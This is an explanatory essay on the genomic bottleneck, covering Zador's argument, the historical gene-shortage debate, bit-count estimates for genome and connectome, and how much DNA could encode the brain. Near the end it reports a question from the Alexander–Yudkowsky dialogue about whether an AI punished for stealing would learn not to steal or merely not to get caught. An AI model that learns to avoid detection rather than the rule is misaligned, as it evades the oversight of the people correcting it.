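# The Genomic Bottleneck: Whether Evolution Passes On Learning Rules or Learned Knowledge

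## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The genomic bottleneck is the limit that the genome's small capacity puts on what evolution can pass to a new brain. The term comes from *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), an essay by Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, on what builders of artificial networks could borrow from biology. The idea bears on an old dispute over how much of an animal's or a person's ability is inborn. Writers on AI have since used it to argue about whether language models and people acquire their abilities in comparable ways.

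A foal can walk within hours of birth. It has had almost no time to learn, so most of what coordinates its legs must be in place at birth. Yet the DNA that built its brain would fit on a memory stick, which is far too small to hold a list of all the brain's connections. The puzzle is how so little information can produce such a capable newborn, and how much it leaves the animal to learn.

### Genomes, brains and networks

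DNA consists of two long strands of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds, A, C, G and T. Each base has a fixed partner on the other strand, so biologists measure a genome in base pairs, and the human genome has about three billion. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. It takes two such answers to identify one of four bases, so a base pair can carry at most two bits, and the whole human genome at most about 750 megabytes.

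A neuron is a nerve cell, and a synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. By Zador's count, a human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with more than a thousand synapses. The connectome is the complete list of which neurons connect to which, with the strength of each connection where it is known. An artificial neural network loosely copies this arrangement. Simple units pass numbers to one another, and each connection multiplies the number it carries by a weight, which corresponds to a synapse's strength. A network in which all N units connect to one another has about N² weights, so in a large network the weights make up nearly all the information needed to describe it. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the network's outputs. The first and largest stage of training for a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict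 the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents.

A prior is everything a learner brings to a task that makes some answers more likely than others before it sees any data. In Zador's example, most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 will give 10 as the next number, but a curve with five free coefficients can pass through those four points and then through any fifth value, including 42. The learner rules out 42 only because it preferred straight lines before seeing the numbers. Every learner needs a prior, because by the No Free Lunch theorem every learning method does badly on some kind of data.

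Zador explains where an animal's prior comes from by describing two nested searches. In the outer loop, evolution selects among genomes over many generations, keeping those whose bearers leave more offspring. In the inner loop, an animal's synapses change during its life according to a learning rule (a procedure by which experience strengthens or weakens connections). Only the genome links the two loops, because an animal's synapses die with it and its young start again from DNA. Engineers, by contrast, can copy every weight of a trained network into the next one.

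### Three claims that people run together

Arguments from the size of the genome usually contain three claims:

1. The genome is too small to list the connections of a large brain.
2. It must therefore hold wiring rules, compressed instructions that each set many connections at once, such as "cells of type A connect to nearby cells of type B".
3. What those rules deliver is mainly the ability to learn, and hardly any knowledge.

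If the genome is too small to list every connection, wiring rules are close to unavoidable, because brains of one species come out broadly alike and something short must account for that. Zador's extreme example is a brain wired as a grid, where a single rule is enough for any number of neurons: each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025), a paper on the physics of biological organisation, points out that real wiring rules do not fix the wiring uniquely, since noise in development and gene activity adds variation that nobody could predict from the DNA.

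The claim about learning does not follow from the other two, because it concerns the content of what evolution passes on, while they concern its length and form. Mice react defensively to a shape that looms overhead. A rule that wires up that reaction may take up very little of a genome, but so may a general-purpose learning rule, so we cannot tell from a count of bits which of them evolution passed on. Another of Zador's examples is the instruction to find whichever network plays Go best, given the rules of the game. This instruction takes one line and picks out an expert player, but carrying it out takes an enormous search. Whether a brain built to that specification would know Go at birth depends on when the search happens, and we cannot tell that from the length of the instruction.

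Part of the learning claim is still sound. *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"* (2016) cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work on complexity, which holds that nothing can be more complex than the program and data that built it. So if the wiring of an adult brain contains more than about a gigabyte of specific detail, the excess came from experience or chance. The commentators concluded instead that the brain is probably far simpler than its number of connections suggests, and that a full list of them would be hugely redundant.

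The amount of detail does not measure its importance either. *The Human Connectome* (2005), which also put the connectome several orders of magnitude above the genome in size, notes that a change to a single base pair can have dramatic consequences, while nobody had shown anything similar for a single synapse. A few inherited bits might therefore determine more of an animal's behaviour than a much larger number added later by experience. A small genome implies "hardly any knowledge" only if the wiring rules leave the circuits for particular behaviours unset, which is a question for biology.

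### The gene shortage

Biologists were arguing about this long before anyone compared brains with language models, though they measured the genome in genes rather than in bits, as Zador does. The French neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, in *Cerveau et apprentissage* (1988), called the problem "parcimonie génique", the economy of genes. By the estimate of the time, human chromosomes held at most 200,000 genes, while the brain had some 100 billion neurons and perhaps 10,000 times as many synapses. A second difficulty, Changeux added, was that chimpanzee and human genomes are very similar although the brains differ a great deal in organisation.

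Changeux gave two answers. One was that genes work in combination and in sequence as an embryo grows, so a small change in the timing of one gene could enlarge a whole region, such as the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. The other, which left more to experience, was that genes strictly fix only which categories of neuron connect to which. Individual neurons at first make too many, overlapping connections, and activity in the nervous system then stabilises some and eliminates the rest. Changeux had set out a mathematical version of this theory with Philippe Courrège and Antoine Danchin in 1973. He cited as evidence water fleas and fish that reproduce by cloning, whose genetically identical offspring still differ in the number of connections that a given neuron makes. There is also evidence from rats. Each muscle fibre has endings from several nerve cells in newborns but from only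 one in adults, and paralysing the muscle slows the loss.

Changeux still dismissed the idea that the newborn brain is a blank slate as plainly wrong on neurological grounds. Much later, in *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag (2020) returned to the comparison with other primates and leaned towards his genetic answer. They proposed that many distinctive features of human wiring might come simply from growing a larger brain on the general primate plan.

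Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, drew a much stronger conclusion from similar numbers. His *Intervening in evolution* (2001), the printed version of a talk at a March 2000 colloquium on the future of evolution, is mostly about extinction and ethics, but it briefly criticises evolutionary psychology, which explains much of human behaviour by inherited predispositions. Ehrlich compared about 30,000 genes with 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, which gives at least a billion synapses per gene even if every gene did nothing but make synapses. He called this a "gene shortage" and concluded that genes could specify the connections only in part, so the environment and culture had to play a very large and often dominant role.

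This argument goes from a small genome to the primacy of learning without considering wiring rules. Dividing the number of synapses by the number of genes is informative only if each gene must specify its own share of synapses, but a rule such as "connect to your neighbours" specifies as many synapses as there are neighbours. *Genes and Cultures* (Ehrlich and Feldman, 2003) makes a fuller case for the primacy of learning, with other evidence. Ehrlich and the geneticist Marcus Feldman cited, for example, the physiologist Jared Diamond's report that people in New Guinea show no inborn fear of snakes, although a third or more of the snake species there are poisonous. They concluded that the environment programs most of the interesting aspects of human behaviour into the brain.

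They also granted that genetic evolution had made vision our leading sense and given us the capacity to develop a vast culture, which comes close to the modern claim that evolution passes on an ability to learn. But they mainly argued about why people and societies differ from one another, whereas the genomic bottleneck bears on what all humans inherit in common. These questions are separate because two people could share an enormous inborn endowment even if every difference between them came from upbringing.

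The reply came from Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, in the book *The Birth of the Mind* (2004). According to a review of the book, Marcus set out to answer both the gene shortage and the argument that young brains are too flexible for genes to matter much. In an interview from the same year, *Language, Biology, and the Mind* (2004), he discussed the finding that humans had some 30,000 genes, where biologists had once expected 100,000. He said the lower count did not undermine the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory of an inborn capacity for language, because the genome is not a blueprint with a place marked for every neuron. He described it as "more like a compression scheme", comparable to a Zip file.

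The mechanism he had in mind depends on the two parts of a gene. One part is the recipe for a protein, and the other, the regulatory region, determines the chemical conditions under which the cell makes that protein. Each gene thus works like an if/then statement in a computer program. The protein may itself be a signal that switches on other genes, so a few genes can set off a long cascade. Marcus (2002), in *How can a small number of genes build a complex mental machine?*, gave the example of pax-6, which sets off a cascade of about 2,500 other genes to build an eye. When the biologist Walter Gehring switched on pax-6 in a fruit fly's antenna, the fly grew an extra eye there.

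This answers the shortage objection to inborn structure, but it does not show how much inborn structure there is. For that, Marcus relied on experiments with infants, which found, for instance, that newborns can tell a face from a scrambled face. He also thought that inborn structure and learning were compatible, because part of what the genome builds is machinery for learning.

His best example is the indigo bunting, which steers by the stars at night. Stephen Emlen, an ecologist at Cornell, raised buntings in a planetarium to find out how. Birds that had never seen stars faced in random directions, while birds that grew up under a normal sky oriented themselves correctly. A third group grew up under a sky that turned around the star Betelgeuse, and they behaved as if Betelgeuse marked north. So a bunting inherits a way of working out a star map, by finding the point around which the sky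 turns, rather than the map itself. This is a learning procedure, but it suits a single task and has a fact about the night sky built into it, so it is hard to classify as either knowledge or an ability to learn.

### Zador's essay and what others made of it

Zador's 2019 essay starts from the amount of data artificial networks need. Researchers had used more than ten million labelled examples to train one system that answers questions about pictures. A child would have to ask a question every second, without sleep, for months to collect as many. Many AI researchers inferred that children must have some powerful way of learning from unlabelled experience. Zador allowed that they might, but doubted that this could be the full explanation, since spiders are ready to hunt at birth and no learning method can work without time. He concluded that most animal behaviour is innate, meaning that the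 animal can do it before it has any experience of the task.

He backed this with an evolutionary argument. Suppose two species perform equally well as adults, but one performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, while the other begins at 50 per cent and needs a month of learning to catch up. The first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. Evolution favours learning when it makes adults perform better than inborn circuits alone could. For example, a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

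Zador then argued that the genome is too small to list a mammal's neural connections, so it must hold rules for wiring them, and that evolution has compressed the results of countless lives into those rules. On this view, training an artificial network corresponds to evolution and lifetime learning together, and Zador suggested, half seriously, that supervised learning could just as well be called "supervised evolution". He also thought the tight limit on the genome might be useful, since short rules are likely to be general. As a sign of this, he noted that genomes can grow much larger than ours, and that the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times the size.

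In the essay that named the bottleneck, Zador accepts the first two claims but takes nearly the opposite position on the third. He was blunter in a set of lecture slides: "Animal learning is no better than machine learning." But in the essay he also describes inborn circuits as a scaffolding that makes rapid learning possible, and he calls humans an outlier that spends more time learning than perhaps any other species. So someone could accept everything he wrote about spiders and colts and still hold that people inherit mostly a capacity to learn.

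Some later work follows Zador's reading. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a study of artificial networks, treats the genome as a compressed record of generations of trial and error, from which an organism grows with abilities it would otherwise have needed time to acquire.

Others have used the same disproportion to argue the reverse, most clearly the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), an interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Patel argued that DNA cannot hold the information for every synapse, so evolution seems closer to finding the algorithm that then does the learning. Later, giving what he took to be the best case against treating evolution as a kind of pretraining, he said of evolution, "It gives us the algorithm to find the knowledge." (Patel put the DNA at three gigabytes, or one byte per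 letter. Two bits per letter are enough, which cuts the size to a quarter but doesn't change the argument.) Karpathy had just cited the newborn zebra, which can get up and follow its mother within minutes, as proof that evolution builds in a great deal. But he agreed that the genome does not store the brain's weights and that some of what it encodes must be learning algorithms.

Two months later Patel raised the problem again in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025). Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, offered an answer that he credited largely to the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, may start with little more than a compact learning algorithm. Evolution would then have worked mostly on older regions underneath, on specific reflexes and on reward functions, the inborn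 signals that mark an outcome as good or bad and so determine what the cortex learns. Reward functions can be very short. Patel compared each to a single line of code, and a thousand such lines would take up almost no room in a genome. Yet each would carry knowledge about the world acquired through evolution, for example that a small dark thing skittering towards the body is worth avoiding.

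## How many bits a genome holds and how many a brain's wiring would need

The claim that the genome is too small to list a brain's connections rests on a simple calculation. At two bits per base pair, the genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. All of that capacity would be available for the brain only if every base were used to build it, but much of the genome may do nothing, and the rest also has to build other organs.

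Now suppose we write down, for every neuron, which other neurons it connects to. We number the neurons from 1 to 100 billion (10¹¹). Picking one number out of N takes log₂ N yes-or-no answers, because each answer can halve the candidates that remain. The logarithm of 10¹¹ is about 36.5, so each entry in the list needs 37 bits. With 1,000 synapses per neuron there are 10¹⁴ entries, which gives:

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes

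3.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 6 × 10⁹ ≈ 600,000

Zador gives these figures and concludes that the genome is "at least six orders of magnitude too small", meaning a million times. His figures come to slightly less than that, but he wrote "more than" a thousand synapses per neuron, and about 1,600 would be enough to reach a million. He also left out the strength of each synapse, which would take a few more bits. His reason was that synapses are noisy, so the brain probably does not set their strengths very precisely.

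A genome that did nothing but list connections, at 37 bits each, would fit about 160 million synapses into its 6 billion bits, enough to cover a piece of brain about the size of a pinhead. Researchers at Harvard and Google found 150 million synapses in one cubic millimetre of human cortex, according to the Human Protein Atlas' *A single cubic millimeter of human brain has generated 1,4 petabytes* (2024).

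### Why the published figures differ

Other papers give different numbers for the same gap, mostly because they round differently or count only part of the brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, puts it at five to six orders of magnitude. It counts only the cortex, with 10¹⁰ neurons and at least 10¹⁵ bits of wiring, and rounds the genome to 10⁹ bits. Those numbers give exactly six orders, while a genome of 6 billion bits gives 5.2. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two bit counts for the whole brain and gets about six orders.

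The figures in terabytes are all for the cortex. The largest, about 400 terabytes, comes from *Brain evolution as a machine learning algorithm*, a set of slides by Alexei Koulakov, a colleague of Zador's at Cold Spring Harbor. Koulakov multiplies 10¹⁰ neurons by 10⁴ synapses each and by log₂ 10¹⁰, or 33 bits, per synapse. He assumes a tenth as many neurons as Zador but ten times as many synapses on each, so the total is again 10¹⁴ synapses. A tenfold change in the number of neurons adds or removes only about 3 bits per synapse, so the answer depends mainly on the total number of synapses.

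That probably explains the lower figures. Shuvaev and colleagues give 260 terabytes, from a formula that multiplies the number of synapses by its logarithm. By that formula, 260 terabytes corresponds to about 46 trillion synapses, roughly half of Koulakov's total. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, a news article about the same study, Koulakov gives 280 terabytes and says this implies 400,000-fold compression (280 terabytes divided by 700 megabytes). The sources for the 260 and 400 terabyte figures both cite one earlier paper, *The molecular basis for the development of neural maps* (Wei, Tsigankov and Koulakov, 2013), so the figures are better read as versions of one estimate than as independent measurements. As a rough check, a whole cortex of about half a litre, with the same synapse density as the cubic millimetre of cortex, would have some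 75 trillion synapses, which is between the two assumed totals.

Some estimates differ because they use another way of recording the wiring. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* first uses a table with a yes or a no for every possible pair of neurons. This takes 10²² bits, nearly all of which record connections that do not exist. It then uses a list of connections in which each neuron's number takes up 64 bits, as it might in an ordinary computer, and gets 1.3 × 10¹⁶ bits. *Lost in translation*, which discusses how much brain architecture people can share, cites a much lower estimate of one bit per synapse. That is too low for a wiring list, because one bit cannot identify which of 10¹¹ neurons a synapse leads to.

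The table sets these estimates against the same genome of 6 billion bits.

| Source | What it counts | Bits | Number of human genomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost in translation* | One bit per synapse | 10¹⁴ | 17,000 |
| Shuvaev and colleagues | Cortex, minimum | 10¹⁵ | 170,000 |
| Shuvaev and colleagues | Cortex, 260 terabytes | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 350,000 |
| Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory | Cortex, 280 terabytes | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 370,000 |
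| Koulakov | Cortex, 400 terabytes | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ | 550,000 |
| Zador | Whole brain, list of targets | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 620,000 |
| *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* | Whole brain, list with 64-bit numbers | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 2.2 million |
| *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* | Whole brain, table of all pairs | 10²² | 1.7 trillion |

### A worm whose wiring would fit

For very small nervous systems, by contrast, the genome can easily hold the full wiring. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Picking one neuron out of 302 takes 9 bits, so a list of its connections needs about 63,000 bits. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that a table with one bit for every pair of neurons would need only about 90,000, plus a little more for the connection strengths. The worm's genome has about 100 million base pairs and can hold 200 million bits, about two thousand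 times as many as the table needs.

Worms of one inbred strain also have largely the same wiring, and Zador treats them as the extreme case in which a genome can encode a lookup table of connections. But the calculation shows only that such a table would fit in the worm's genome. The genome might still use rules, since a short set of rules can produce the same wiring as a full list.

The human genome is only 30 times the size of the worm's, while the human brain has more than 300 million times as many neurons. If each neuron has 1,000 synapses, a genome as large as ours could list the wiring of about 330,000 neurons at most. A mouse brain has far more neurons than that. Kerstjens, Michel and Douglas (2022) estimate in *Constructive connectomics* that a plain record of a mouse's connections would take at least 10 terabytes, while its genome holds less than one gigabyte. They call these numbers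 rough, but even a thousandfold error would not close the gap.

### What the count proves

A string of G bits can take 2ᴳ different values, so if everything else stays the same, genomes of G bits can produce at most 2ᴳ different wiring diagrams, however development works. For the human genome, that limit is 2 to the power of 6 billion, a number with 1.8 billion digits. The number of possible wiring diagrams has about 10¹⁶ digits, according to *The Mind-Brain Relationship as a Mathematical Problem*, which assumes 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses. Human-sized genomes can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the possible diagrams.

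Even the most efficient code for the wiring would not fit in a genome. A list of connections also records their order, which a perfect code would leave out. A code that has to work for every possible choice of k things from a much larger number n needs at least about k log₂(n/k) + 1.44k bits. For 10¹⁴ connected pairs out of 10²² possible pairs, that is 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits, a quarter less than Zador's figure but still more than 460,000 genomes can hold.

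But evolution only had to find a way to build some diagram that keeps an animal alive, not a code that works for every diagram, and the count does not rule out any particular one. The reason involves two different measures of information, which *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) compares in detail.

Claude Shannon's entropy measures the average number of bits needed to transmit one message from a source whose message probabilities are known. It is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over all possible messages, where p is the probability of each. When N messages are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N. The figure of 37 bits per synapse comes from this formula and assumes that each neuron is equally likely to connect to any other.

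Entropy depends on the range of possible messages, not on their content. If a sender can send only two messages, each conveys at most one bit, even if both are long, complicated books. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that if we treated an animal as one choice among all the life forms on Earth at one time, its DNA would seem to contain only about 100 bits, which is far too low.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a single object is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then stops. A regular object has a short program, much as "one billion" is quicker to say than most other numbers of about that size. Switching programming languages changes the length by no more than a fixed amount that does not depend on the object.

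Zador's grid, in which each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours, shows how much the two measures can differ. With 10¹¹ neurons, a list of the grid's connections has 4 × 10¹¹ entries of 37 bits each, or 1.5 × 10¹³ bits in total, about 2,500 human genomes. But a program for the same grid needs only a few lines for the rule and another 37 bits for the number of neurons. Making the grid ten times larger adds three or four bits to the program. Shuvaev and colleagues describe a variant in which the neurons come in two colours and connect only to their nearest neighbours of the opposite colour, which makes the network more complex and the rule slightly longer.

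A short program may be able to generate a brain's wiring even though real brains look much messier than grids. *Low Algorithmic Complexity Entropy-deceiving Graphs* (Zenil, Kiani and Tegnér, 2016) builds a network from the binary digits of π. The digits fill in a table of which points connect to which, with 1 for a connection and 0 for none. About half of all possible connections exist, and they look like the results of coin tosses. If the digits of π are as evenly mixed as mathematicians believe, the table has the highest possible entropy, yet a short program can generate it. There is also no general procedure for finding an object's Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short description of a brain's wiring would show that the wiring is simple, but failing to find one would leave the question open.

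For this reason, I don't accept the conclusion in *Lost in translation* that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ between people because the genome has too few bits to specify it.

A regular grid of connections could be identical in every person, whatever its size. The conclusion therefore requires evidence that the architecture is irregular, and the number of synapses is not evidence of that.

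A short recipe must also produce something useful. Shuvaev and colleagues note that simple rules readily build repeating modules, like those of the retina, but that such modules cannot directly encode specialised knowledge, such as a rat's inborn fear of the smell of foxes. Such knowledge takes extra bits, and the genome may have room for a good deal of it. Its 750 megabytes could hold more than a thousand novels as plain text, which is much more space than a list of things worth fearing would need, though only a tiny fraction of what a list of synapses would take.

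### Objections to the count

A child inherits more than DNA, because the contents and layout of the egg cell also carry information. *Information as a Manifestation of Development* gives the example of the sea urchin, whose larva has two body axes. One is already present in the structure of the egg, and the other emerges as the embryo develops. An axis can guide a great deal of later growth, but specifying a direction takes very few bits. The egg also supplies the machinery that reads the DNA, without which the genome could build nothing. But the mother's body makes that machinery largely by following her own DNA, so it is unlikely to contain hundreds of terabytes of wiring instructions that the DNA lacks.

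The environment could supply far more information than the egg, but mostly after the brain's basic wiring is in place. According to Kerstjens and colleagues, this wiring forms before birth in vertebrates, when hardly any information arrives from the outside world. An animal acquires what comes later through the senses during its own life, so it adds nothing to what evolution passed on.

Another objection is that development is noisy, so one genome can produce many different brains. This is true, and a particular brain can therefore contain far more detail than its genome, just as the results of 10¹⁴ coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than 10¹⁴ bits. But natural selection preserved the genome, not the random outcomes of development, so the extra detail is variation that selection did not shape. Grünwald and Vitányi explain how to divide an object's description into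 a regular part, which they call meaningful information, and accidental noise. The genome has to supply only the regular part. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) propose something similar in *The Genomic Code*, where they compare the genome to a generative model, a kind of artificial network that can produce many examples of a type from a compressed description of what they have in common.

Random variation in wiring can still be useful. Lachi and colleagues modelled a genome that stores only the average and spread of connection strengths for each pair of cell types, and each simulated brain draws its connections at random from that range. They proved that brains drawn this way perform better on average than a single brain built from the average values. Variety also makes it more likely that some individuals will survive when conditions change. Of this variation, the genome passes on only the spread,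 which takes one number per pair of cell types. Offspring don't inherit the connections an individual happened to draw, even if those worked well. If neural activity then keeps the connections that work, as in Changeux's theory, the added design comes from whatever shaped that activity.

Another fair objection is that the count uses the adult brain. Many adult synapses record experience, so the genome would not have to specify them, and the ratio of 600,000 overstates what it would have to specify. *Cellular computation and cognition* estimates that rewiring could store 10¹¹ bits in the cortex if each of 10¹⁰ neurons there could form or withdraw synapses on just ten others, which is about 17 genomes' worth. But the genome still could not hold the list of connections. Even if experience accounted for 99.9 per cent of synapses, the remaining 10¹¹ would need 3.7 × 10¹² bits, or about 600 genomes.

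The last objection is that genome capacity may never have limited evolution, since our genome is about average for a mammal but far smaller than the lungfish's. A genome 40 times the size of ours could hold about 2.4 × 10¹¹ bits. A list of the human brain's connections would fill 15,000 such genomes, so the first claim still holds. The objection is stronger against the idea that evolution passed on little knowledge for lack of room, because a longer genome was apparently possible if more inherited knowledge would have helped our ancestors. However, extra DNA may consist of repeats and so not add information, and a long genome may have disadvantages of its own. Whether our ancestors were short of room depends on how much of the 750 megabytes is functional, and how much of that functional part concerns the brain.

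## How much of the genome could carry information about the brain

Most human DNA seems to have no effect on survival or reproduction, and much of the rest serves other organs as well as the brain. Under reasonable assumptions, this lowers the upper limit from 750 megabytes to between 1 and 90, with a middle estimate of 14.

### Functional DNA

Between 1 and 2 per cent of the human genome codes for proteins. Estimates by Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, imply that selection maintains about 33 million letters of this portion, or about 8 megabytes at two bits per letter. But each group of three letters, which could hold 6 bits, specifies only one of 20 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) or a stop signal. A choice among these 21 options takes 4.4 bits, which reduces the total to about 6 megabytes.

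The regulatory regions, which determine when and where a cell makes each protein, mostly lie outside the DNA that encodes proteins. Biologists look for them using signs of purifying selection. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but harmful ones tend to die out because their carriers leave fewer offspring. A stretch of DNA that has changed unusually little over millions of years is therefore probably useful.

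Rands and colleagues lined up the genomes of pairs of mammals and marked each place where one genome had gained or lost letters. These insertions and deletions fall at random in DNA without a function, so the lengths of the stretches between them follow a predictable curve. Real genomes have far more long, uninterrupted stretches than the curve predicts, and the excess gives the amount of DNA under selection.

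Humans and mice share only about 69 million letters of this kind, or 2.2 per cent of the human genome, while humans and horses share about 111 million. Closer relatives share more because regulatory DNA is gained and lost over time. About half of the functional DNA that doesn't code for proteins has turned over in the last 130 million years. Extending this trend to the present gave an estimate of 253 million letters under selection today, or 8.2 per cent of the human genome (likely range 7.1 to 9.2 per cent). At two bits per letter, 253 million letters can hold 63 megabytes. The extrapolation assumes that the total amount of functional DNA has stayed constant, and Rands and colleagues admitted that they had no formal justification for this.

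Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome* (2010) compared the human genome with those of 33 other mammals and found 1.35 million slowly changing elements that cover about 7 per cent of the human genome. Comparisons with distant mammals miss regulatory DNA that became useful only recently. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* (2023) found evidence of such DNA in regulatory elements that have changed slowly only among primates. Data from 141,456 people show signs that selection still removes mutations in these elements.

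A much higher figure, 80 per cent, comes from ENCODE, a large project to catalogue the working parts of human DNA. ENCODE's researchers ran many biochemical tests, such as whether cells copy a stretch of DNA into RNA or whether proteins attach to it. About 80 per cent of the genome gives a positive result in at least one test. But a positive result shows only that some activity occurs there, and the body may not need that activity. For instance, cells copy introns, which are stretches within genes, into RNA, then cut them out and mostly discard them. The total also depends on which tests the researchers chose and how strong a signal they required. Rands and colleagues concluded that much of what ENCODE listed could disappear without affecting fitness. The parts of the catalogue most likely to matter, such as sequences that code for proteins and the exact spots where regulatory proteins attach,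 add up to 9 per cent of the genome.

### The brain's share

By the usual estimates, about four in five human genes are active somewhere in the brain, but most of those are also active in organs such as the liver and kidneys. Many of them run processes that every living cell needs, such as releasing energy from sugar. Neurons would die without these genes, but the genes don't specify which neurons should connect.

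However, it would be wrong to count only the genes that no other organ uses. The eye-building gene pax-6 also helps form the pancreas, and embryos use the same few families of signalling molecules to lay out limbs, guts and brains. A gene can have several regulatory regions, each of which switches it on in a different tissue, so the brain-specific part may be a regulatory region beside a gene that the whole body uses. Nearly nine tenths of the DNA under selection lies outside protein-coding sequences, and we don't know how much of it regulates genes in the brain. A low guess for the brain's share of functional DNA is a tenth, and a high guess, which includes everything the brain shares with other organs, is four fifths.

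Another uncertainty is how many bits each selected letter holds. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) start with a simple count, which takes 7 per cent of 700 megabytes and gives 49 megabytes, enough for about 80 English books. They explain why they distrust this method with a model in which the effect of every letter depends on every other letter. Evolution in the model starts from a random genome and stops when no single change would help. With 5 million letters, it stops after about 17 changes. Any further change would then do harm, so the simple count gives 10 million bits, even though nearly all the letters are still as random as they were at the start. The model is an extreme case, but genes interact in all living things, so the simple count is probably too high.

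The count can also miss information. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, simulated a trait that depended on 1,000 sites, each with a tiny effect. Selection put only about 0.09 of a bit into each site, so each site looked almost as it would by chance, but together the sites held 88 bits. DNA that shows no sign of selection might therefore hold a fair amount of information about traits that depend on many genes. They expect DNA that does show signs of selection to hold less than two bits per letter, because other sequences could often do the same job.

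The table combines these uncertainties. Its low and high shares of the genome, 3 and 15 per cent, are the ends of the range that Rands and colleagues found in earlier studies. Its middle figure of 1.5 bits per letter is close to what protein-coding DNA holds.

| Estimate | Share of genome under selection | Bits per selected letter | Brain's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 1 | 10% | 1 MB |
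| Middle | 8.2% | 1.5 | 30% | 14 MB |
| High | 15% | 2 | 80% | 90 MB |

The brain's share is the least certain number in each row, but every row strengthens the claim that the genome cannot list the brain's connections. Zador's list is about 600,000 times too long for the whole genome and more than 30 million times the size of the middle estimate, 14 megabytes. Still, 14 megabytes can hold the text of about 23 books, which is enough for both a learning rule and a good deal of specific knowledge.

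### The 7.5 megabytes

A smaller figure than the middle estimate comes from *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the transcript of a chatroom conversation between the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, posted in January 2023. Alexander asked whether an AI that people punished for stealing would learn not to steal, as most children do, or only not to get caught. Yudkowsky replied that children learn the moral lesson because evolution prepared them for it, and he estimated how much room that preparation could take up. He started from 750 megabytes, supposed that 90 per cent of it was junk, and then supposed that 10 per cent of the remainder consisted of "neural wiring algorithms":

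750 MB × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.5 MB

Yudkowsky's estimate of how much of the genome is junk agrees well with Rands and colleagues, who found no sign of selection in about 92 per cent of it. He gave no source for the brain's share, and introduced both percentages with "let's say". His result falls inside the range in the table, but it is a rough guess.

Steve Byrnes discussed the 7.5-megabyte figure in the comments on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. He thought part of this information describes how the brain learns, including several learning algorithms, network architectures, and settings that vary by location in the brain and by age. He thought the rest is for calculating rewards and other training signals, and for running reflexes and housekeeping such as the heart rate. He compared all this to code that AI engineers already write. He was unsure what Yudkowsky had in mind instead, and wondered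 whether Yudkowsky thought evolution resembles pretraining, with the 7.5 megabytes more or less specifying millions of individual weights.

The dialogue doesn't support that guess, which Byrnes put as a question. Yudkowsky called the contents wiring algorithms and contrasted evolution's search through compact algorithms with the training of much larger networks. He also described humans as having 7.5 megabytes of "evolution-learned data doing runtime learning" on terabytes of experience. He thought an adult's spinal cord alone probably contains more information than the whole inheritance, and that the extra information arises as the wiring rules run and the brain learns. So both men accept that the genome holds compact rules and that the brain then learns a great deal.

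They disagree about how specific the rules are. Yudkowsky wanted the 7.5 megabytes to include whatever makes it easier for people to reason about cheats than about abstract symbols. He also suggested that empathy began as some very simple circuits on top of older machinery for predicting other people. A response to upbringing may itself need a lot of inherited structure, he argued, and he compared it to the way some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather. Such an animal needs more inherited machinery than one that grows thick fur regardless, because it must also have a sensor for cold and a link from the sensor to the fur.

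His evidence about cheats was the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards and choose which ones to turn over to check an if-then rule. They do badly when the rule is about numbers and colours but much better when it is about under-age drinking, and some psychologists have inferred that humans have an inborn cheat detector. In the comments, Byrnes offered a simpler explanation, that the drinking rule is so familiar that people can guess it without understanding "if" and "then". Another commenter tried the task on text-davinci-003, a language model from OpenAI. The model failed the abstract version ten times out of ten, but got nine out of ten right when the rule was about keeping hands off hot stoves. It has no evolved cheat detector, so the pattern can arise from learning alone. That weakens this evidence for a detector in people, though it doesn't show that they lack one.

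### How fast selection can write

If more than 90 per cent of the genome is idle, its length probably did not limit what evolution could pass on. New instructions could have replaced idle DNA without lengthening the genome. The rate at which selection can add useful information to the genome may be a tighter limit.

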